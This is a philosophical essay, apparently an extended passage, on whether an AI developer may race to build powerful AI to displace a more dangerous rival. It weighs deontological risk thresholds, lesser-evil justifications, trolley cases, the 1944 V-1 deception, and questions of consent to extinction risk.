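Ignoring small risks also removes any reason to reduce them. In another of Barrington's cases, a clinician ignores risks below one in 500,000. An ordinary dose of vaccine has a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. The clinician mixes in a chemical that turns the dose pink and raises the risk a hundredfold, to one in a million. Since both risks are below the cut-off, the clinician has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose.

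In Barrington's alternative, Filtered Maximization, the agent first scores each act by its expected breaches of duty and rejects any act that scores below a set floor. The agent then picks the best of the remaining acts, still counting their small risks. In Barrington's illustration, a killing scores −10 million and the floor is −1,000, so no act may have more than a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone. Both vaccines pass, but the clear one is better. The score also depends on the number of victims. An ordinary car with a one-in-10-million chance of killing a pedestrian scores −1, while a car with the same chance of a crash that would set off the world's nuclear weapons scores −8 billion.

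On these figures, a project that might kill everyone passes only if its risk is below about one in 80 trillion. The racing argument could still succeed, because Barrington allows duties of equal rank to offset each other. If saving lives ranks equally with not killing, the deaths a developer prevents can raise its score. If saving a life also counts for a tenth as much as a killing, the developer passes when it averts about ten times the risk it imposes, which is a relative threshold with *k* = 10.

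Without such offsetting, the floor faces the skier problem again, because two acts that score −600 each will pass while the pair, at −1,200, will not. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that any absolutist view that sets a fixed limit on how risky an act may be, whether it measures risk by probability or by expected harm, will permit some risks one at a time but forbid them as a series. His example is a society that can secure its future happiness by running a small risk, every week, of causing a child to live in torture. Each week's risk is below the limit, but the combined risk eventually exceeds it.

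Lee-Stronach finds that two kinds of absolutism escape this problem. One ranks avoiding wrongdoing strictly above doing good, which matters only for breaking ties. A developer that held this view would have to stay out of the race if joining made it even slightly more likely to kill anyone, however dangerous the rival. The other puts a ceiling on how much the good can count. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100, and killing an innocent person scores −1,000, one may take up to a 10% risk of killing somebody to save enough others. But near the ceiling, further lives count for almost nothing. Barrington imagines a charity president who will save five million people whichever car he drives to work. One car would save one more life but cost him a dollar more, and under the ceiling he should keep the dollar. The ceiling is also a poor basis for thinking about extinction, because it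 would make averting eight billion deaths hardly more important than averting a few million.

A threshold deontologist can solve the problem more simply by weighting both the harm averted and the harm imposed by their probabilities. Shooting one skier saves ten people and causes 0.04 expected innocent deaths, a ratio of 250 to 1. Shooting both saves 20 and causes 0.08, which is the same ratio. In general, if each of two acts averts at least *k* times the harm it imposes, so do the two together, provided that they avert different harms. Tarsney objects that weighing expected harms this way gives up most of what made deontology distinctive. It does give up absolutism, but a threshold deontologist has already done that, and *k* still gives the constraint extra weight.

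Lazar and Graham (2019), in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, also think deontologists should weight reasons by probability, but they deny that one must always do what comes out best. They suspect that most people who think one may turn a trolley from five people towards one would not say that one has to. Lazar and Graham explain this by saying that it takes more to justify a requirement to harm someone than a permission to do so. If they are right, a developer with a sound argument for joining the race is still permitted to stay out of it, so it can't defend joining by claiming that morality required it.

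Lazar and Graham also discuss how much risk of wrongdoing one may run. Suppose that five people will die unless a bystander pulls one of two levers. One lever diverts the trolley towards one person and the other towards two, which is too many to kill to save five. The bystander doesn't know which lever is which. Lazar and Graham think he may still take some risk of pulling the wrong lever, and a greater risk if he could save 20. A fixed cut-off for acceptable risk can't allow for this. Defenders of racing may welcome the point, since nothing is worth more than humanity's survival. But racing could also kill everyone, so the higher stakes count against it too.

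### A developer that lowers the total from 20% to 17%

The choice of rule matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. If a careful developer stays out of the race, its rival will certainly build the first powerful AI system, and the total risk of catastrophe is 20%. If the developer joins, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. The developer's system would have a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, while the rival's would have a 24% chance because the competition made it hurry. The total risk is then half of 10% plus half of 24%, which is 17%.

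The developer averts 10 percentage points of risk, because half the time it displaces a rival that would have posed a 20% risk. It imposes 7 points, 5 through its own system (half of 10%) and 2 through haste (half of the extra 4%).

One possible rule allows the developer to join if doing so lowers total risk. A second allows it to impose no more than one point of risk, however much risk it averts. A third requires it to avert at least five times as much risk as it imposes.

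| The developer's system | Averted | Imposed | Total risk | Lower the total | Impose at most 1 | Avert five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risky, rival hurries | 10 | 7 | 17% | permits | forbids | forbids |
| Riskless, rival hurries | 10 | 2 | 12% | permits | forbids | permits |
| 10% risky, no haste | 10 | 5 | 15% | permits | forbids | forbids |
| 4% risky, no haste | 10 | 2 | 12% | permits | forbids | permits |

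The first rule permits joining in every case. A fixed threshold would too, because the harm averted is far above it, and past that point only the net result counts. The cap is hard to accept because it forbids joining in every case, even when the developer's own system is perfectly safe and its presence cuts the total risk from 20% to 12%.

The five-times rule is more discriminating. To justify imposing 7 points of risk, the developer would have to avert 35, which is more than the whole danger. Since it averts 10, it may impose only 2, and the rival's haste alone adds that much, so the developer's own system would have to be riskless. If the rival did not hurry, the developer could build a system with a risk of up to 4%. A small change in the rival's behaviour therefore matters as much here as a large improvement in the developer's own safety.

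Even a lower multiple of two would forbid the developer to join, because it averts only about 1.4 times the risk it imposes. To meet that threshold, its system could carry a risk of at most 6%.

The right figures to compare are the 10 points of risk that the developer averts and the 7 that it imposes. The developer might prefer to subtract its own risk before comparing. When it arrives first, it replaces a 20% danger with a 10% one, so it could claim to avert 5 points there and impose only the 2 that come from haste, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. It could even claim to avert 3 points overall and impose none. But subtracting its own risk first would remove the extra weight that the multiple gives to what the developer itself does.

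### One release or thirty-five

AI companies release one system after another, which raises the skier problem on a larger scale. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2023 name for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%, arguing that humanity faces many other existential threats and that the hope of AI saving it from them is worth such a risk.

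Häggström does not give his own figure, but he puts it far below the present danger, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. Writing just before OpenAI released GPT-5, he warns against applying the parameter to single releases. If a 2% risk were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 raised to the power *n*, so the chance of catastrophe is about 18% after ten releases and exceeds 50% after 35. Keeping the total risk from 35 releases to 2% would limit each to a risk of about one in 1,700.

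Aaronson's 2% was for AI development as a whole, so the objection applies to a company that uses the figure for its next product, not to Aaronson. The arithmetic also requires each release's risk to be independent of the others. If every system relied on the same training method, and that method were either lethal from the first release or permanently harmless, 35 releases might be hardly more dangerous than one. But companies make each new system more capable, and having survived weaker systems is only limited evidence that a stronger one is safe.

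A relative threshold gives no protection if a company counts the same benefit repeatedly. Suppose a developer averts 10 points of risk by staying ahead of its rival, which takes five releases that each carry a 2% risk. It could defend each release as imposing 2 points to avert 10, which satisfies the five-times rule. But together the five releases impose about 9.6 points to avert the same 10, so the developer has barely lowered the total risk. It can count those 10 points again only if the later releases remove some new danger from the rival.

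When several companies impose risk, even honest accounts may not be enough. Ten firms that each kept within a 2% budget would together expose everyone to a risk of about 18%, and the people exposed have no reason to care how the firms divide it. Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests a different test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Traffic might pass, since most people who bear the risk of other people's driving also benefit from being able to drive or ride. A race among a few companies would be harder to defend, because nobody designed it as a system and most of those at risk have no say in it.

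### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

These calculations need figures, and Häggström points out that nobody has reliable ones for new AI models. He compares the situation to the first nuclear test in 1945. Manhattan Project physicists had asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and reported that ignition was very unlikely, but they recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The test went ahead. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, called for further research, and released it.

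Suppose that informed people's estimates of the risk range from 1% to 15% for the careful developer's system and from 15% to 40% for an unhurried rival's. The developer still arrives first half the time, and haste still adds 4 points to the rival's risk. On the estimates that favour the developer most (1% and 40%), joining averts 20 points of risk and imposes 2.5, a ratio of eight to one. On those that favour it least (15% for both), joining averts 7.5 points and imposes 9.5, raising the total risk from 15% to 17%. People who agree on the five-times rule could therefore disagree about whether the developer may join.

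The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views about how to act when probabilities are imprecise. On one view, what one ought to do is indeterminate if the estimates conflict. That may be true, but it gives little guidance to a company deciding whether to build. On another, an act is permissible if at least one of the admissible estimates supports it. The developer could then join even under the five-times rule. But its rival could probably find an estimate that supports racing too, and the entry reports the worry that such a view would permit everything in practice.

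A third approach is to be cautious, which can favour either joining or staying out. The worst estimate of the total risk is 40% if the developer stays out and 29.5% if it joins, the latter combining a 15% risk from its own system with a 44% risk from a hurried rival's. Someone who wants to guard against the worst outcome should therefore join. But if the aim is to avoid doing a grave wrong, one should look at the least favourable ratio of risk averted to risk imposed, and stay out. This second kind of caution fits a constraint better, since constraints concern what one does oneself. Häggström takes a similar view, holding that developers should have to show convincingly that a system's risk is small before they deploy it.

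A defender of racing can answer that this burden constrains only the developers who accept it, so if a careful developer waits until it can prove its case, a rival that proves nothing will build the technology first. This answer has some force, since requiring a project to be justified under every estimate anyone might hold would forbid almost all risk. But it relies on a high estimate of the risk the rival poses, and that estimate is disputed.

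At the least, a threshold can require the developer to be as pessimistic or optimistic about itself as it is about its rival. If it assumes the worst about both, it averts 20 points of risk and imposes 9.5, a ratio of about 2 to 1. If it assumes the best about both, it averts 7.5 and imposes 2.5, a ratio of 3 to 1. In both cases, joining lowers the total risk but fails the five-times rule. The developer can reach a ratio of 8 to 1 only by assuming the best about itself and the worst about its rival.

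Some requirements don't depend on the exact probabilities. Lee-Stronach holds that if one act is less wrongful than another and otherwise just as good, only the less wrongful act is permissible in a forced choice between them. The clinician should use the clear vaccine even without knowing exactly how deadly either dose is. Likewise, if a developer could make a system safer with another month of testing and still keep its lead, it has to do the testing, whether the danger is 1% or 15%.

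## Lesser-evil justifications and their conditions

The duty to do that extra month of testing is one of several conditions on harming some people to protect others. Philosophers call the justification for such harm a lesser-evil justification and usually introduce it with the example of a runaway trolley.

A trolley is heading towards five people. A pedestrian can pull a switch that will send it down a side track, where it will kill a workman who can't get out of the way. Most people think she may pull the switch. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer say in *Lesser-Evil Justifications* that, in general, someone may act against a right if this prevents enough harm relative to how stringent the right is. McMahan says in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners* that the harm averted must also be substantially greater than the harm done, and that there must be no other way to avert it.

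### Liability and the lesser evil

A lesser-evil justification differs from one based on liability. A person is liable to defensive harm when he has lost his right against it through his own conduct. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, contrasts two cases. In one, a man kills a villain because nothing else will save the villain's innocent victim. The villain is liable, so the killing infringes no right of his, and nobody owes his estate an apology. In the other, a man running to save an infant at the edge of a cliff knocks over a bystander and bruises his ribs. The bystander has done nothing to lose his right against harm, so the rescuer infringes it, though justifiably, and owes him an apology or compensation.

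Almost everyone whom frontier AI endangers is a bystander. A farmer in Bolivia has done nothing to make AI dangerous, so a developer that puts him at risk has to show that doing so averts a much greater harm. Even if a reckless rival were liable to some kinds of harm, a catastrophe would harm bystanders too.

### Must the pedestrian turn the trolley?

Most philosophers who believe in constraints think that the pedestrian may turn the trolley but does not have to. Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, argues that she must. Her argument has three premises:

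1. One must minimise harm to others if one can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable cost.
2. Turning the trolley minimises harm and does not violate the workman's right (although it infringes it).
3. Turning the trolley does not cost the pedestrian anything unreasonable.

On this argument, turning the trolley is a rescue. People who can save a drowning child with little sacrifice must do so. If the pedestrian may save the five despite the workman's right, it is hard to see what could excuse her for leaving them to die.

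Gordon-Solmon and Pummer accept the second and third premises but reject the first. Frowe herself allows that the pedestrian may either turn the trolley or not if her reasons on each side are exactly balanced. Such ties would be rare, since the chance to save somebody's leg as well would break one. But the reasons might be only roughly balanced. Someone torn between careers in corporate law and philosophy might remain torn if the law firm offered a little more money, but the same offer would settle a choice between two otherwise identical firms. Saving lives and respecting a right may be as hard to compare as the two careers, in which case one more life need not settle the choice. In Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's illustration, the pedestrian must not turn the trolley to save one person, may, but need not, turn it to save between three and 18, and must turn it to save 100.

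*Must We Turn the Trolley?* (Graham 2023) also argues that turning the trolley is optional, as Graham did earlier with Lazar. Rough balance seems a better account of the case than exact balance, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if a right not to be killed weighed exactly as much as some number of lives.

The dispute greatly affects when a developer would be obliged to race. Suppose that joining the race becomes permissible when a developer averts five times the risk it imposes. A developer that averts 10 percentage points of risk and imposes 2 just meets that threshold. If Frowe is right, it would be obliged to race if it made its system slightly safer, so that it imposed only 1.9 points. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer suggest, also as an illustration, that it might take five times as much good to make an infringement obligatory as to make it permissible. The developer would then be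 obliged to race only if it averted at least 25 times the risk it imposed, which would mean imposing at most 0.4 points.

On Frowe's view, a developer almost always has either a duty to race or a duty to stay out. If a careful developer's factual claims were true, withdrawing would usually be wrong. The developer could argue that racing would burden it unreasonably, but this would not be very convincing if it expected to make money.

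### Thomson's change of mind

Thomson had long held that a bystander may turn the trolley away from five people and onto one workman, but she withdrew this view in *Turning the Trolley* (2008). Suppose the switch has a third setting, which sends the trolley towards the bystander himself. He does not have to choose it, because morality does not require him to give up his life. But if he won't, Thomson thinks he can't decently make the workman die instead, so he must let the five die. Removing the third setting does not change whether he would have been willing to die, so he may not turn the trolley in the ordinary case either. Thomson holds that even a bystander who would gladly have died for the five may not turn the trolley onto the workman, because the workman has not agreed to die for them.

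Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, replies that people's unwillingness to make a sacrifice themselves reflects on their character but does not determine what they may do. Someone too selfish to suffer a blackened toenail to save five lives should still blacken another person's toenail to save them. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, also objects to the argument from consent. She thinks one may put a shield around the five even if it will deflect the trolley towards someone who has not agreed to this and is not obliged to.

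These replies defeat the argument from unwillingness. The argument from consent is harder to assess, because people who share Thomson's new view of the trolley may feel the same way about the shield.

A developer that stays out of the race resembles the bystander, since it would let a rival cause a catastrophe. If Thomson is right, saving five people for each person killed is not enough to justify the killing. A threshold deontologist could accept that and still allow the bystander to turn the trolley to save a thousand people. Thomson's view therefore need not rule out racing, but it would make *k* greater than five for this kind of killing. Her argument from unwillingness has little force against developers, because their own staff would die with everyone else in the worst case. Her argument from consent fully applies, because the rest of humanity has not agreed to the risk.

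Thomson still held that the trolley's driver must turn it, because he would otherwise kill the five himself, whereas a bystander who did nothing would only let them die. A company could claim to be in the driver's position if its existing systems would cause a catastrophe unless it built better ones, but the racing argument rests on the premise that the danger comes from someone else.

### Necessity

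McMahan imagines bombers in a just war who can save 100 civilians by destroying a target near a border. Nothing else would save any of the civilians, but the explosion will throw debris onto a village in a neutral country and kill the five people who live there. If a radio warning would let all the civilians escape, the bombers would have no justification for killing the villagers, even though the bombing would still save twenty times as many people as it killed.

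A developer's alternatives to joining the race might include campaigning for an international agreement or giving the rival its safety research. An alternative can make joining unnecessary even if it is not certain to work. In the earlier example, the developer lowers the total risk from 20% to 17% by joining, but imposes 7 points of risk itself. If it could instead campaign for an agreement with a 15% chance of removing the danger altogether, the total risk would also be 17%, and the developer would have imposed none of it.

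Whether any real alternative is that promising is a question of fact, and the answer may depend on which options an actor has. Racing could be necessary for a company, which can't sign a treaty, but unnecessary for the government that encourages it, which can.

### Proportionality

Causing five deaths to save 100 people seems proportionate, but proportionality depends on more than numbers. McMahan holds that someone may not defend himself from a murderer with a grenade that will also kill two bystanders, but may shoot the murderer even if he is a surgeon who would have saved two patients the next day. Two innocent people die either way, and the difference seems to be that the grenade kills them, whereas shooting the surgeon only prevents their rescue. This supports giving extra weight to the risk a developer itself imposes, as a relative threshold does.

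Some benefits do not count towards a lesser-evil justification. Rodin describes a surgeon who has promised to be home by six and drives through town at 200 miles an hour. He reasons that if he kills a pedestrian, he can use the organs to save a patient who would otherwise die, so no more people will die than if he drove slowly. This clearly does not excuse him. But if he were hurrying to fetch his wife, also a surgeon, to perform a life-saving operation, the life she would save could count in his favour. Rodin concludes that unintended harm can be offset by the good results of what someone is trying to do, but not by the good results of the harm itself.

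A developer might argue that if its system caused a limited disaster, the shock would persuade governments to regulate AI. Under Rodin's principle, the developer can't count that benefit. It may count cures for diseases if finding them is part of its aim, but only cures that would come later or not at all without its participation, since the rival's system might discover many of the same ones.

### A lesser evil or the least?

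Ferzan (2015), in *Finding Old Puzzles in New Places*, a review for the law journal Jotwell, asks whether it is enough to do more good than harm when one could have done the same good with less harm. For example, someone speeds to hospital with a sick friend when calling an ambulance would have endangered fewer pedestrians. In another case, a man can save five people by turning a trolley towards either one stranger or two people he despises, and he is willing to save the five only by killing the two.

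Consider a man at a switch who could save five people from a trolley by killing one person, but who saves them by killing two. A strict necessity condition forbids this, because killing one would have been enough. But the five would rather he killed two people than did nothing. Kamm provides some support for leniency. Suppose it is permissible to make rich people pay a small amount to save many lives, and the richest should pay first. Choosing somewhat less rich people instead would be wrong, but Kamm doesn't think this alone makes it impermissible to take their money. Her reasoning does not extend to the trolley case, however, because the less rich lose no more than the richest would have lost, while the man at the switch causes an additional death purely out of spite.

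A developer is in a similar position if it will join the race only to build the design it prefers. Suppose it could displace a rival's system, which carries a 20% risk, by building one with a 4% risk, but it is willing to build only a more profitable design with a 10% risk. The profitable design is a lesser evil than the rival's system, but it is not the least evil available. The developer's unwillingness to build the safer design does not justify imposing the additional risk. However, the safer design would not be a real alternative if it took so long to build that the rival finished first.

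### Who should bear the cost?

Adam Hosein (2014) defends the principle that people who help others should bear the burdens of doing so themselves where they can, instead of passing them on. Suppose bombers drop a bomb that will save 100 civilians, but the debris will kill some villagers. The villagers have a shield that will throw the debris back at the plane, killing the bombers instead. The 100 civilians will live either way. Ferzan explains that Hosein thinks the villagers may use the shield.

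A developer can't confine a catastrophe to its shareholders, but it can fund more safety work from its profits, give up revenue from products it has not tested properly, and insure itself against disasters that would leave survivors to compensate. If it refuses and leaves the public with the extra danger, it fails Hosein's test even if joining lowers the total risk. Kamm objected to Thomson's claim that one may not impose a sacrifice one would refuse to make, but she was discussing people who are not required to give up their lives. Keeping a larger profit is a much weaker reason for passing on a danger than keeping one's life.

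People may also resist a danger that someone else is justified in imposing on them. McMahan has come to doubt that the villagers may shoot the bombers down, but he thinks, provisionally, that they may jam the plane's bomb doors, because this would kill nobody and would only prevent a rescue. A country might likewise refuse to host a developer's data centres without having to show that the developer is in the wrong. McMahan adds that the villagers would have to let the bombers proceed if enough lives were at stake, and a developer that claims to be preventing human extinction will say that its case meets this condition.

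### Side effects, means and new dangers

Suppose the pedestrian can stop the trolley only by pushing the workman in front of it. Most people think she may not push him, although the numbers are the same as before. A common explanation is that pushing him uses his body as a means of saving the five, whereas turning the trolley would save them even if the side track were empty. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer think that one may kill someone as a means when enough is at stake, but that this takes far more to justify than killing someone as a side effect. In their illustration, one must save at least a hundred people to justify pushing the workman, but only three to justify turning the trolley.

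The danger from racing is normally a side effect, since the developer's plan would work at least as well if its system were perfectly safe. If the plan relied on the danger, the developer would be using people as a means and would need a much stronger justification. For example, a developer might build a system that could kill everyone to frighten its rival into stopping, or release a flawed system to learn from the injuries it caused.

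Harm can be hard to justify even as a side effect. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley case in 1967, with the driver at the controls. She also described a doctor who can save five patients with a gas that will kill one bystander who can't be moved. Using the gas seems wrong. Kamm thinks it would also be wrong to stop the trolley with a bomb if a fragment would kill somebody nearby. In both cases the rescuer creates a new danger, while turning the trolley only redirects an existing one.

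Racing is more like the bomb than the switch, because the developer builds a second dangerous system. A defender of racing therefore can't cite the trolley case to show that averting five times the harm one imposes is enough. McMahan suspects the difference between creating and redirecting a danger is fairly small, since he thinks his bombers, who create one, are justified at twenty to one. But his case doesn't show whether five to one would be enough.

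### Helping to create the emergency

Rodin describes a man who provokes somebody with diminished responsibility into attacking him, so that he can kill the attacker and plead self-defence. The plea fails because the man is largely responsible for the danger. Rodin is discussing liability, but he thinks that responsibility for the danger also makes harm harder to justify as a lesser evil, though it doesn't rule it out.

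Two other cases suggest that people who started a danger have no extra permission to harm others to avert it, but may still do what a stranger in their place would be permitted to do. Thomson imagines a doctor who has caused the organ failure of five patients and could save them by killing a healthy man for his organs. She thinks he has no more right to do so than any other doctor, even though he will have killed the five if he lets them die. Kamm imagines a driver who is thrown from his trolley and lands beside a switch, and thinks he may turn the trolley.

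Now suppose the total risk from AI would have been 12% if a developer had kept quiet, but its boasts alarmed its rival into moving faster and raised the risk to 20%. The developer then joins the race and lowers the risk to 17%. Joining has reduced the risk by 3 points, but the developer's conduct as a whole has increased it by 5.

If the developer planned all this, it resembles Rodin's provoker and can't use the 20% to justify joining. If it did not foresee how the rival would react, it may join on the same terms as a newcomer, since people should not lose a chance of protection because of who endangered them. It must still answer for the 8 points it added. Many real cases will fall in between, as when a company expects its announcements to alarm competitors but makes them to attract investors.

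### What the developer owes

The man who bruised the bystander's ribs can apologise and pay the medical bill, but he could not compensate someone he had killed. Rodin suggests that this may explain why we so rarely accept a lesser-evil justification for killing someone intentionally, and that it may also call for stricter limits on unintended deaths in war. If so, *k* should be higher for a risk of death than for a risk to property, since part of what makes it acceptable to break down a neighbour's fence to stop a fire is that the fence can be mended.

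A developer whose AI might kill everyone has to pay any compensation it owes beforehand, perhaps through a public share in its profits. This would give people something for the risk, but it would not amount to consent, because those who thought the payment far too small would face the same danger as those who were happy with it.

### Moving the flying bombs

In 1944 the British government considered exposing some Londoners to more danger to protect a larger number. *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm* (Burri 2015) reconstructs the case from wartime files. Germany had begun firing V-1 flying bombs at London in June. The Germans were probably aiming at Charing Cross, in the centre, but the bombs landed on average about four miles to the south-east, in Dulwich. To correct their aim, the Germans relied on reports from spies, many of whom were secretly working for the British. Sir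 Samuel Findlater Stewart, who chaired the Home Defence Executive, proposed that these double agents report real explosions selectively. The Germans would then think they were overshooting and move their aim further south-east, away from the most crowded districts.

An official report estimated that moving the bombs' average point of impact six miles south-east would save 1,600 lives a month, while a shift to Charing Cross would cause 500 more deaths. On 28 July, with Churchill absent, ministers rejected the plan. They did not think the government should authorise heavier bombing of parts of south London, and feared that "their position would be indefensible" if it became known that they had. They told the officials to confuse the enemy instead. Stewart replied that this was impracticable, and on 15 August the ministers, with Churchill now present, approved a cautious version of the deception.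 The average point of impact eventually lay in Beckenham, eight miles south-east of Charing Cross, which suggests that the officials did move the bombs.

The estimate of 1,600 lives does not show that the plan was proportionate, because it is a net figure. The plan could have saved 2,000 people and killed 400 others, which is five saved for each one killed, or saved 2,400 and killed 800, which is only three. Developers that report only how much they lower the total risk likewise leave out how much risk they impose and how much they avert.

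Burri argues that the additional deaths in south London would have been a side effect of the plan, but she thinks the ministers had another good reason to hesitate. Stewart's plan would have made one group bear most of the attack. Most of those people were poorer than the politicians north of the river, whose own offices in Whitehall the plan would have protected. By contrast, when the government put up barrage balloons over thinly populated countryside to stop bombs on their way to London, it exposed people there to a little more danger but spread some of the burden away from those who were worst off. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would not single out one group, but those who decide to race may still gain far more from racing than most of the people they endanger.

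Burri concludes that moving the bombs could be justified if the government kept trying to end the attacks as hard as it should have tried if it had not moved them. Otherwise it would be risking lives in south London partly to save itself trouble. Under the same condition, a developer would have to keep trying to end the race after taking the lead. If it ought to have supported a treaty to stop the race while it was behind, it ought to support one when it is ahead, even if it would lose its lead, as long as the treaty would also stop its rival.

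## Putting people at risk for their own protection

The workman on the side track dies so that five other people can live, and he gets nothing in return. Racing seems different because, if a rival's AI would endanger everyone, a developer that displaces the rival protects the same people it puts at risk.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong put numbers to this in an argument about Anthropic that Samin began in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*. Suppose somebody at Anthropic thinks powerful AI has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe if Anthropic builds it and a 30% chance if another company does. Suppose also that the catastrophe is extinction and that only the first system built matters. By building it first, Anthropic halves everyone's chance of being killed, including that of the farmer in Bolivia.

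A lesser-evil justification is much easier to accept when everyone's chance of dying falls. Alexander complained that thresholds turn people into resources for others, but in this case the developer isn't sacrificing anyone for anyone else. It is also harder to see why the developer should have to avert several times the risk it imposes. Here it averts 30 percentage points and imposes 15, so a five-times rule would forbid it to build. Each person would then be twice as likely to die because of a rule that is supposed to protect her.

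Oddly, the argument works best for extinction, the worst catastrophe. Vaccinating a million people might prevent a hundred deaths and cause one. The vaccine lowers everyone's risk of dying beforehand, but it still kills someone who would probably have lived without it. Extinction would not single out a minority in this way. If the developer's system is lethal and the rival's would have been harmless, everyone loses, and in the opposite case everyone gains. A smaller disaster, such as an engineered plague that kills one person in ten, would again divide people into victims and survivors.

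If the right against risk protected only people's chances of survival, *k* could fall almost to 1 for racing. But rights also give people a say in what others do to them. Surgery is a good test of how much that matters, because a surgeon who operates on a patient without her consent can improve her chances and still wrong her.

### Three patients

Suppose an illness has a 30% chance of killing a patient. An operation would cure it but has a 15% chance of killing her.

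- **Unconscious.** She has left no instructions, and by the time she wakes it will be too late to operate. The surgeon should go ahead.
- **Awake but not asked.** She is in the next room. The surgeon is sure she would agree, so he has a nurse sedate her and operates. He wrongs her, even if the operation succeeds and even if she would have said yes.
- **Refusing.** He asks and she says no. She may distrust his figures, or want to see her daughter married on Saturday before she risks anything. He may try to change her mind, but he may not operate, even if the illness is 90% fatal.

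The operation improves the patient's chances equally in the first two cases, so the improvement can't explain why only the first is permissible. The required ratio, *k*, is close to 1 for the unconscious patient, but no ratio seems high enough to justify operating on the patient who refuses.

In the same thread, Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, compared building dangerous AI to murder. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, preferred to speak of actions that may lead to death, and thought it fine for a surgeon to perform a dangerous operation on someone with a deadly illness. He considered it reasonable to introduce some new risks if a person's overall chance of dying goes down. Pace replied that dangerous surgery without consent is wrong, and that if the patient died, the family would have a right to sue the surgeon or have him prosecuted for murder.

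Pace's rule is too strict for the unconscious patient and Nanda's is too permissive for the one who refuses, so the right rule depends on which patient humanity resembles. Nanda had practical doubts about treating public warnings as requests for consent, partly because governments often fail to do what informed citizens would want. That makes humanity like a patient who has trouble making herself understood. But a surgeon whose patient speaks another language should send for an interpreter, unless the patient will die before one arrives. A developer can claim the same urgency only if the time it takes to ask would let the rival win. AI companies have talked publicly about these dangers for years, which weakens the claim that there is no time to ask.

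### Ageing as the illness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the danger of extinction from AI, builds a set of models around the surgery comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is more like a risky operation for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

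No rival appears in this argument. If it is sound, even a developer without competitors could have good reason to gamble with everyone's lives.

Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch cut their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, they would have about 1,400. Launching now rather than never therefore raises life expectancy if

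(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success meant living 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would be one third.

Developers could also launch later. Waiting allows safety research to reduce the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. In one version of the model, the risk starts at 20%, research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and people discount future years of life at 3% a year. The best policy for people alive today is then to launch after 2.6 years, or after 11.3 years if the risk starts at 50%. In both cases, the risk has fallen to about 15% by launch. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but if pressed for a practical upshot, he would move quickly towards the capability and be prepared to pause briefly before full deployment.

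There are two complaints against playing Russian roulette with a sleeping victim: he gains nothing from it, and he has not agreed to it. The surgery comparison answers only the first, because a patient who stands to gain from an operation may still not have agreed to it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the analysis ignores the patient's preferences and leaves a utilitarian planner to decide whether and when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that one can study what would be good for her without settling who should decide. This is a fair defence of the models, since a doctor has to work out the odds before explaining them. But it also means that the 97% figure doesn't establish what a developer may do to people who have not agreed.

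In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks the omission suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset".

### Consent from one person and from eight billion

A person gives actual consent when she agrees in words or by an act that plainly means the same. Hardly anyone has consented in this sense to a risk of extinction from AI. Subscribing to a chatbot does not express such consent, and many of the people at risk have never used one.

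Silence might count as consent in some circumstances. Pace thought it might be merely "morally murky" to build a potential doomsday machine if the developer loudly told the public what it was doing and asked to be shut down, and another participant in Samin's thread compared this to asking for consent. But silence can count only when the people who stay silent could have objected effectively. The farmer in Bolivia can't stop an American company, though American voters might be able to.

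Hypothetical consent, the agreement someone would give if asked, helps to explain why the surgeon may operate on the unconscious patient. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since they already run risks every day for lesser pleasures. This is plausible if the risk is one in a million, but people who would accept that risk might not accept one of 15%. Häggström imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth running in order to live to 1,000. He thinks the person would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would most likely find the question absurd.

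Both guess what people would say, even though someone could ask them. A defender might add that those who refuse are confused about their own interests and would agree if they thought clearly. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects imposing a 95% risk of killing everyone for the chance of very long lives. A surgeon could also claim that any patient who refuses an operation is confused, but we do not let surgeons operate on that ground.

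Collective consent is agreement that a group gives through a procedure, such as a vote, and that also binds the members who disagree. In his 2025 paper, Häggström discusses a problem Hansson raised about it. If a project needs the consent of everyone it affects, each person has a veto, and hardly any large project could go ahead. If it needs less than that, some people bear the risk without having agreed to it. Hansson thinks one should not call this informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

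Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent does not suit projects on this scale. He compares AI with geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which could also affect nearly everyone on the planet. He wants democratic consent instead, given in elections where AI risk is at the centre of the campaign and the voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

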